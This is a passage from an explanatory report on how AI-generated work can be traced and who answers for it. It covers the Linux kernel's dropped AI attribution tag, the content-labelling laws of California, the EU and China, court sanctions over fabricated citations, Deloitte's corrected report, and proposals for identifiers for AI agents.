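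Corbet (2026) circulated Brauner's shorter tag on 22 July, in *coding-assistants: simplify attribution*, to see whether there was a consensus. He mentioned that at least one maintainer was removing the tags from patches before applying them, so a contributor could follow the rule and the kernel's history would still not record the model.

### One commit in ten

Corbet had counted 706 tagged commits, about 5% of the total, in the first test release of version 7.2. By the seventh test release of version 7.3, LWN had counted 1,884 tagged commits out of 18,533, or about 10%, according to Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026). Nobody could tell whether the share had grown because developers were using AI more or because they were admitting it more.

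The number of missing tags is also hard to estimate. In October, Airlie guessed that about 90% of contributors now used LLMs, but those contributors may not use them for every patch. If AI helped with only half of the commits in 7.3, about four in five of the AI-assisted commits had no tag.

In September, Torvalds released an unusually large test version of Linux and joked that AI was an easy thing to blame. Constantin (2026), in *Torvalds blames AI for Linux 7.3-rc2, mostly in jest*, noted that the kernel already had a tag that could show whether AI was responsible, and that nobody had checked. But counting tags would have given only a minimum number of AI patches, so it would have missed an increase caused by untagged ones.

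The maintainers met again in Prague on 8 October. Linux Stans reports that some contributors had never read the rule, while others knew about it and kept quiet, partly because they feared a backlash. Torvalds thought many were ashamed of using AI, and he worried that a compulsory tag might discourage people from using the tools. Thomas Gleixner half-jokingly proposed a `Not-assisted-by` tag. Arnd Bergmann said it would help him decide whom to spend time helping, which gives people who use AI a good reason not to disclose it. Corbet repeated his view from July that the project should either enforce the rule or drop it. Shuah Khan still found the compulsory tag useful, but the group agreed to drop it.

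Levin, who had written the rule, posted a patch to remove it the next day. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports that Kroah-Hartman now supported the removal. Pinchart argued that the project should still set clear expectations about AI, even if some people ignored them. Torvalds sarcastically told him to stop using compilers and write in assembly language instead, but also argued that developers must understand the code they submit, whatever tools they use.

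On 16 October Linuxiac cautioned that the project had not yet merged Levin's patch. By 5 November *AI Coding Assistants* no longer had a section on attribution or any mention of the tag, so the maintainers appear to have merged the change. The tags already in the Git history are still there.

### What developers still have to disclose

The current Linux kernel documentation still bars AI agents from signing off and holds the human submitter fully responsible. Its *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* also asks contributors to be open about where their code came from. It suggests that they name their tools, include or summarise their prompts, identify the affected parts and explain how they tested the result. A contributor can do all of this without giving a model version.

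Attendees at the Prague meeting suggested putting this information in the cover letter, the email that introduces a set of patches. That helps a maintainer who is deciding how to review them. But Git doesn't normally store cover letters with the commits, so someone tracing a model's work years later would have to search the mailing list's archive for descriptions that each developer had worded differently.

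The current page also tells AI assistants how to fix bugs. They must try to reproduce any nontrivial bug, write a fix, test it and state what they could not test. These instructions address the time maintainers were wasting on unverified bug reports, a more immediate problem than the one the version tag addressed.

LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a blog post, attacks the decision to drop the tag. It argues that when terrible defects appear, nobody will easily be able to tell whether an LLM introduced them. This is a fair complaint about future commits, although most AI-assisted commits probably had no tag even under the old rule. The post also argues that companies could escape the kernel's licence, because purely AI-generated code has no copyright in the United States and nobody will know which code that is. This argument is weaker, because the kernel contains decades of human-written code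 whose copyright never depended on the tag, and the tag didn't show which lines a model had written.

### Responsibility without the tag

Linux required a human sign-off on every patch, whether or not the patch named a model. A product's name could therefore never replace a person's, which is what critics of version labels fear will happen. If a patch with the four lines above had corrupted people's files, other developers would have asked Hung and Wentland about it, as they would today.

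The tag was supposed to help with tracing, but developers used it too inconsistently for that. Suppose a court rules against a model that helped with 1,000 commits, of which developers tagged 200. Searching for the tag would find those 200 but not the other 800. To be confident that they had removed the tainted code, developers would also have to examine the untagged commits, which the tag was meant to spare them.

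A partial record is more useful for security flaws. Developers could compare a few hundred tagged commits from each of two model versions and might discover that one often omits checks on the size of its input. They would have to be careful, because people who add the tag may also review their code more thoroughly. But once they knew about the flaw, they could search the whole kernel for it, regardless of who or what wrote the code, so the tags would have helped even though most were missing.

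### Why automatic logging might do better

The Linux rule depended on thousands of people remembering to disclose something that could count against them. A coding tool can automatically save the model's identifier from each response, so a company that has its programmers use one such tool can collect a nearly complete record. The company can also keep that record private until a court ruling or a newly discovered flaw makes it relevant, which avoids the advertising and much of the embarrassment of public disclosure.

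Levin expected AI tools to read the documentation and add the tag themselves. But a developer could delete the tag, or copy code from a chat window into a patch that the tool never edited. The kernel project can't prevent this because it doesn't control its contributors' computers. Contributors' employers might also refuse to share any logs they keep.

An airline with a refund chatbot is in a better position, because it can log on its own server which model version produced each answer. A software company can't learn quite as much from its logs, because programmers often rewrite a model's code before they submit it, and the logs don't show how much of the final patch the programmers wrote.

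## What must a record name besides the model?

A passenger who got a false answer about a refund from a chatbot could not find out whom to write to from even a perfect log of model versions. An investigator would also need to know who wrote the chatbot's instructions, what it could do and who allowed it to go live. California, China and the EU differ on which facts must accompany AI-generated content. California requires a version, China requires company names, and both are optional under the EU's code on marking.

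### California's hidden label

California's AI Transparency Act, operative since 2 August 2026, requires providers to put a machine-readable "latent disclosure" in the images, video and audio that their systems generate. Under the original wording of the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.3*, the disclosure covers the provider's name, the system's name and version number, the time and date, and a unique identifier. The provider can write these into the file or link to a permanent web page that provides them.

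Lawmakers amended the Act within two months. According to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), the amendment, SB 1000, took effect on 30 September. The Act had covered only systems with more than a million monthly users, and it now covers any generative AI system that the public in California can use. Providers no longer have to offer users a visible label. The bill's author worried that visible labels lead people to assume that everything without one is authentic, according to a statement in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000* (2026).

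The hidden label still had the same four items, but "version number" became "version information". Both wordings refer to the AI system's version, which is not necessarily the model's. A provider could probably comply by writing "Atlas Studio 5" in every picture while changing the weights behind Atlas Studio every month. The unique identifier could make up for this if the provider kept a private log linking each identifier to a model version, but the disclosure rule doesn't require one.

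The Act doesn't apply to AI-generated text, as Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) points out. This is its biggest gap, since it leaves out refund answers, legal briefs and computer code. The hidden label also doesn't name the deployer. If the airline advertised with a misleading AI-generated picture of its cabins, the label would name the company that made the image generator, not the airline. People harmed by a picture can't sue under the Act. When it took effect, only the attorney general and other public officials could enforce it, with penalties of $5,000 per violation per day.

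A provider's licensees might also disable the label. Once a provider knows that a licensee has done this, it has 72 hours to end the licence or send the licensee a notice, and the licensee then has 96 hours to fix the system or stop using it. But Morrison Foerster notes that providers don't have to monitor their licensees, so one that doesn't may never learn of the change or have to act.

### The EU's code on marking

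Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required providers to mark AI-generated content in a machine-readable way. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gave systems already on the market until 2 December. Providers can show that they comply by following the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026).

The code uses "will" for what is mandatory, "encouraged" for what it recommends and "may" for what it only allows. Signatories "will" record in signed metadata whether AI generated or manipulated the content. They are "encouraged" to add the system's name, the provider's name and the time, and they "may" also add the model's identifier and version number. PLMJ's *Code of Conduct on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026) lists the version among the recommended details, which makes the code sound stricter than it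 is.

A file that satisfies the European code could lack three of the four items that California requires. The academics who chaired the drafting of the code described it as aligned with California's rules in the California State Senate's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026), and that may be true of the general approach.

Unlike California's Act, the code covers text. Plain text can't carry metadata, so the code relies on a watermark, but it exempts very short text. Freshfields reads "very short" as under 200 tokens, so the chatbot's false sentence about refunds would carry no mark.

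A log would be more useful in the refund case, but the code makes logging optional. Freshfields notes that the first draft had required it "where necessary". Signatories that keep logs to recognise their own content must limit them to the output, and the code rules out any general commitment to keep prompts. Such a log could confirm that the system wrote "within 90 days", but not whether the airline's instructions contained the same mistake. These limits apply only to logs that help detect AI content, so the airline can keep fuller records for other purposes if data protection law allows.

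The AI Act separately requires deployers to label deepfakes and AI-generated text that informs the public about matters of public interest. Jones Day's *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice on Marking and Labelling* (2026) explains that the text needs no label if a human has reviewed it and someone has taken editorial responsibility. PLMJ adds that, under the code, deployers should identify that party publicly. A newspaper can therefore leave the label off a reviewed article if it names who is responsible for it, but this rule doesn't require a newspaper that uses the label to name anyone.

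### China names the companies

China's rules have applied since 1 September 2025. The Chinese central government's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025) cover text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes, and require hidden labels in the metadata of generated files. Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling* translates the standard that sets the format. Without two reserved fields, and with descriptions in place of real values, a label looks like this:

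```
{"AIGC": {
  "Label": "1",
  "ContentProducer": "name or code of the generating service",
  "ProduceID": "that service's number for this item",
  "ContentPropagator": "name or code of the platform",
  "PropagateID": "the platform's number for this item"
}}
```

A `Label` of 1 means AI generated the content, 2 means it may have, and 3 means somebody suspects it did. The format has no field for a model or its version. It does name the company that generated the content and the platform that distributed it, which neither California's label nor the European code requires.

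The standard defines the generating service as whoever offers it to the public. If a company builds a public app on another developer's model, the label will probably name the app's operator, not the developer. That is useful to a regulator who wants to know whom to contact, but less helpful to an engineer looking for other apps with the same fault, unless the operator has kept its own record of the model. The Measures require logs to be kept for at least six months when a user asks for a copy without the visible label, but they set no such period for ordinary copies.

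OCPL's *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* (2026) reviews the rules after almost ten months. The metadata was as easy to lose as it is elsewhere, and sellers on the shopping site Taobao offer to remove visible watermarks. In early June the author still found many obviously AI-generated videos without labels on WeChat and Rednote, two large platforms. Platforms also mislabel human work as AI-generated, and some artists have livestreamed their drawing to prove that they didn't use AI. The label may still help with content that nobody has tried to disguise, but a person who spreads a damaging fake has a strong reason to remove it.

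### Logs for high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act has stricter rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that employers use to select staff or that banks use to judge whether people can repay a loan. *Article 12* requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records have to help people spot risks, monitor the system and recognise substantial modifications. The article doesn't mention a model version, although it would be hard to recognise a modification without knowing what was running before.

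For remote biometric identification, such as finding a wanted person's face in a crowd, Article 12 requires the log to include at least the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the identity of the people who verified the result. None of the other rules described so far requires a record of the human who checked an AI's work.

Companies don't have to keep any of these logs yet. In July 2026 the EU postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and lending, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The refund chatbot would probably never count as high-risk.

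According to the aai-institute's *Record keeping*, deployers will have to keep the logs for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose calls for it. Six months is short for a legal dispute. The Civil Resolution Tribunal decided Jake Moffatt's claim about 15 months after the chatbot answered him, and he had a screenshot, which not every claimant would have.

| Rule | Does it require a version? | Whom must the record name? | What does it leave out? |
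|---|---|---|---|
| California's Act | Yes, of the AI system | The provider | Text, deployers and human reviewers |
| EU marking code | No | Nobody, though a signature may identify the provider | Very short text and, in the metadata, deployers |
| China's labelling rules | No | The generating service and the platform | The model's developer, if another company runs the service |
| AI Act logs, from December 2027 | Not expressly | People who verify biometric matches | Systems that aren't high-risk and most older ones |

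### Why public labels shouldn't name users

None of the public labels has to name the user, and doing so could put some users in danger. Suppose a woman uses an image generator to make a poster about domestic violence. If the file contained her name, anyone who received it, including the man she had left, could identify her. Anonymous critics of a government or an employer would face a similar danger.

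She also couldn't undo the mistake. Under the amended Californian Act, the free tool that reads hidden labels can reveal personal information only if the person has expressly agreed. According to an analysis in the California Legislature's *SB 1000*, the person must first be warned that nobody can retract the information from copies already in circulation. A device's serial number can identify someone even if the name is left out, so the Act's original definition of personal provenance data included device and service details that could reasonably point to a particular user. The European code recommends keeping any necessary private information in a separate part of the metadata.

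A unique identifier can protect privacy and still let investigators trace an output, much as a car's number plate does. Everyone can see the plate, but the owner's name is in a register with restricted access. A provider can likewise put a random number in a picture and keep a private record that links the number to an account, a prompt and a model version. Someone harmed by the picture can quote the number in a complaint, and a court can order the provider to disclose the record. The provider should use a new number for each picture, because a permanent number for each user would let anyone collect all of that user's pictures, and if one of them identified the user, it would reveal who made the rest.

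Companies also have reasons to keep other details private. A system prompt may contain trade secrets or clues that help attackers, and publishing the name of the clerk who approved a letter invites harassment. A customer mainly needs to know that AI wrote the answer, which company is responsible for it, when it was written and how to complain. An investigator or court should be able to get the rest, under confidentiality rules where necessary.

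The company that might be at fault holds the most important evidence. It could make tampering easier to detect by giving an outside body a hash of each day's log. The European code helps outsiders a little. Anyone who checks content for an AI mark can download a signed result with the time and a hash of the content. A journalist could use this result to show that a file carried a mark, even if the file later changes or disappears.

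### Why a chatbot can't be an author

In early 2023, after several papers had listed ChatGPT as an author, academic publishers had to decide whether software could be named as one. *Nature* and many other journals refused to allow it, reasoning that an author must be accountable for the work and that software can't be. The Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals, added that an AI tool can't declare a conflict of interest or manage a copyright agreement.

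The journals still wanted authors to disclose the tool. If authors used AI to write or edit a manuscript, the medical journal *JAMA* asks them to give the tool's name, version, manufacturer and dates of use, and to describe what it did. They must also confirm that they take responsibility for the result. Readers can use the version to judge or repeat the work, and can send any complaint to a person. Like the Linux kernel's tag, this depends on authors telling the truth about using AI, but their names are on the paper even if they lie.

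### The lawyer who signs

Courts could more easily decide who should answer for AI mistakes because a lawyer already had to sign each filing. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 New York case, the lawyer Steven Schwartz used ChatGPT for research, and it invented six court decisions. His colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing that cited them without checking them. The judge, Kevin Castel, saw nothing inherently improper in using AI for help, but he fined both lawyers and their firm $5,000 jointly for failing to check the cases and then standing by them after the court questioned whether they were real. Schwartz explained that ChatGPT had supplied the cases, but the lawyers were still responsible, regardless of which version he had used.

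In *Lacey v. State Farm*, a 2025 California case, a lawyer used AI tools to prepare an outline and sent it to colleagues at another firm, who put its contents into a brief without knowing where they came from. About nine of the 27 citations were wrong. Michael Wilner, a retired judge appointed by the court to handle part of the case, ordered the two firms to pay about $31,000. If the lawyer had labelled the outline "drafted with AI, citations not checked", somebody would probably have checked them. The warning about the citations would have helped more than the name of the model.

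Some American judges responded to such cases by requiring lawyers to disclose AI use. In 2023 Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, told lawyers to certify either that no generative AI had drafted their filings or that a human had checked whatever it drafted. Such a certificate makes a lawyer state that the checking took place, though it doesn't identify the tool.

Other rules apply to more than the person who signs. In 2025 the High Court in London told managing partners and heads of barristers' chambers to take practical measures against false citations, so a firm can't leave the matter to junior staff alone. *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026), from the Governor of California, announced a law that stops lawyers from fully handing over core legal work to AI, and another that stops employers from relying only on AI to discipline or dismiss someone.

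Naming a human reviewer helps little if the review is a formality. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) explains that employers who rely mainly on an automated system for a decision such as a dismissal must have a human "corroborate" its output. A manager who has to click through 50 dismissals in ten minutes has little control over the results but can still be blamed for them, a position Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". The record should therefore also show how long the review took and whether the manager had the power to say no.

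### Deloitte's reissued report

In July 2025 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a report it had commissioned from the consultancy Deloitte for about A$440,000. The report examined a system that automatically penalises people on welfare who don't meet their obligations. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited publications that didn't exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment.

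The department published a corrected version in October. Its description of the methods now included Deloitte's use of tools based on Azure OpenAI GPT-4o, Microsoft's hosted version of OpenAI's model. Deloitte agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. The department said the report's findings and recommendations had not changed.

The model's name contributed little to this outcome. Rudge found the errors by looking at the references, and the department could claim money back because it had a contract with Deloitte. The disclosure didn't include which version of GPT-4o Deloitte had used. It also didn't establish that the model had invented the references, and Deloitte didn't publicly say that it had.

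Surprisingly, the disclosure showed that the department itself licensed and hosted the tool. A record that gave only the model and its host would have pointed to OpenAI, Microsoft and the department, but not to the consultants who put false references in a report and sent it to their client. If Deloitte had disclosed in July that it had used AI, the department would at least have had a reason to check the references before publishing the report.

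### Identifiers for AI agents

A report or legal brief usually has a name on the cover, but an AI agent may send an email, place an order or delete a database without the other side knowing whom it is working for, or even that it is an AI. *IDs for AI Systems*, by Chan and colleagues, addresses such cases by proposing an identifier for each instance of a system, such as a single chat session, because thousands of copies of one model version may be running at once. Anyone dealing with the agent could use the identifier to look up information about the system, including its safety certifications and whom to contact if it malfunctions.

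Such an identifier would have had a limited effect in the PocketOS case. Railway already knew whose account the deletion command came from. But if the command had included an agent's identifier, Railway's software could have detected that no human was typing and prompted Jer Crane to confirm the deletion.

Chan and other colleagues developed the idea in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), which discusses tying an agent's actions to a person or company with a legal identity. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), Tobin South and colleagues describe how this could work using the same protocols that let people sign in to one website with an account from another. If a customer sent an agent to buy a plane ticket, the process would go roughly like this:

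1. A login service checks who the customer is and issues a signed token, which is a small digital certificate.
2. The agent has its own token, which identifies it and describes the system behind it.
3. The customer authorises a further token that links the other two and sets limits, such as "flights only, up to $500, until Friday".
4. The airline's website checks the signatures and the limits before it accepts the order.

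If the agent then bought a $2,000 ticket, the tokens, unlike the model version, would show that the customer had never authorised it and that the airline's website should have refused the order.

One objection to identifiers is their cost. Someone would have to verify operators, run the registers, cancel stolen identifiers and answer queries, which would be harder for small developers than for OpenAI. Most chats are also harmless. Chan and colleagues accept that identifiers make most sense where an AI system could have a large effect, for example by moving money or contacting real people. Limiting them to such uses would avoid much of the expense.

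The loss of anonymity is harder to deal with. People can now read about an illness online without giving their names, but they might lose that freedom if their agents had to identify them to every website. A trusted company could hold the names and reveal one only when a court ordered it to, but its database would be valuable to hackers and to governments that wanted to watch their critics. "Personhood credentials", which Steven Adler and colleagues proposed in 2024, would avoid such a database by letting people prove that they are real without revealing who they are. But a court couldn't use an untraceable credential to identify someone who misused an agent.

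Evasion may be the biggest problem. A fraudster can download a model, run it at home and leave out the identifier, and an agent that operates an ordinary web browser can look like a person. Websites could refuse visitors without identifiers, but they would turn away humans too. A fraudster could also register the agent to a company with no money. Identifiers seem most promising where a business already has to know its customers, as banks do, and can reject agents without identifiers. They would help much less with anonymous posts on social media.

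### A record for one disputed answer

The table shows a full record the airline could have kept of the false refund answer its chatbot gave on 18 June 2026. The values are invented. "Public" means the customer would see the entry next to the answer.

| Field | Entry | Question it answers | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference number | R-70418 | Which answer is in dispute? | Public |
| Time | 18 June 2026, 14:02 UTC | Which fare rules and software were in use? | Public |
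| Deployer | The airline, with an address for complaints | Who must reply to the customer? | Public |
| Model version | `atlas-2-2026-04-02`, with the provider's name | Would another version have made the same mistake, and who else uses this one? | Customer on request |
| System prompt | Revision 41, full text, last edited by the fares team on 3 March | What had the airline told the model to say? | Investigator or court |
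| Tools and permissions | Fare lookup, read-only, not used for this answer; no power to issue refunds | What could the model look up, and what could it do? | Investigator or court |
| Approver | Head of customer service approved revision 41 on 4 March; nobody reviewed this answer | Who decided that the chatbot was ready, and did anyone check its answer? | Investigator or court |
| User | Booking number and conversation | Who received the answer, and what had she asked? | The customer, the airline and a court |

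The expert who examines the dispute in October would probably start with the system prompt. If revision 41 allowed applications within 90 days, and the airline had abolished that rule on 1 June, the model was repeating a rule the airline had left in the prompt. The expert would then ask the fares team why it hadn't updated the prompt, and ask the head of customer service to identify who should have noticed.

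If revision 41 contained the correct rule, the expert would look more closely at the model. The chatbot had a fare lookup tool and didn't use it. If reruns showed that only `atlas-2-2026-04-02` repeatedly answered without using the rule or the tool, the airline would still have to deal with its passenger, but it would have a reason to complain to the provider, and the provider would have a reason to warn its other customers.

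The permissions show how much damage the mistake could do. This chatbot could only give information, so the harm was a misleading promise. If it could have issued refunds, the same mistake might have cost the airline money on hundreds of bookings before anyone noticed, and the expert would want to know who had allowed it to issue them.

A person can't read every chatbot answer before a customer does, so a field for "human reviewer" would usually be empty or false. But somebody chose to put revision 41 into service, and the airline should record that person's name and the tests they saw, because an approver who asked for more testing and was overruled should be judged differently from one who never asked.

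No single company could fill in the whole table. The airline knows its prompt, its permissions and its staff, but it relies on the provider for the model version. Both would need to store the same reference number and keep their records for as long as a customer can bring a claim, which in British Columbia is generally two years. If the provider deleted its logs after 30 days, the airline's expert could still read the prompt in October, but couldn't check the airline's note of the version against the provider's records.
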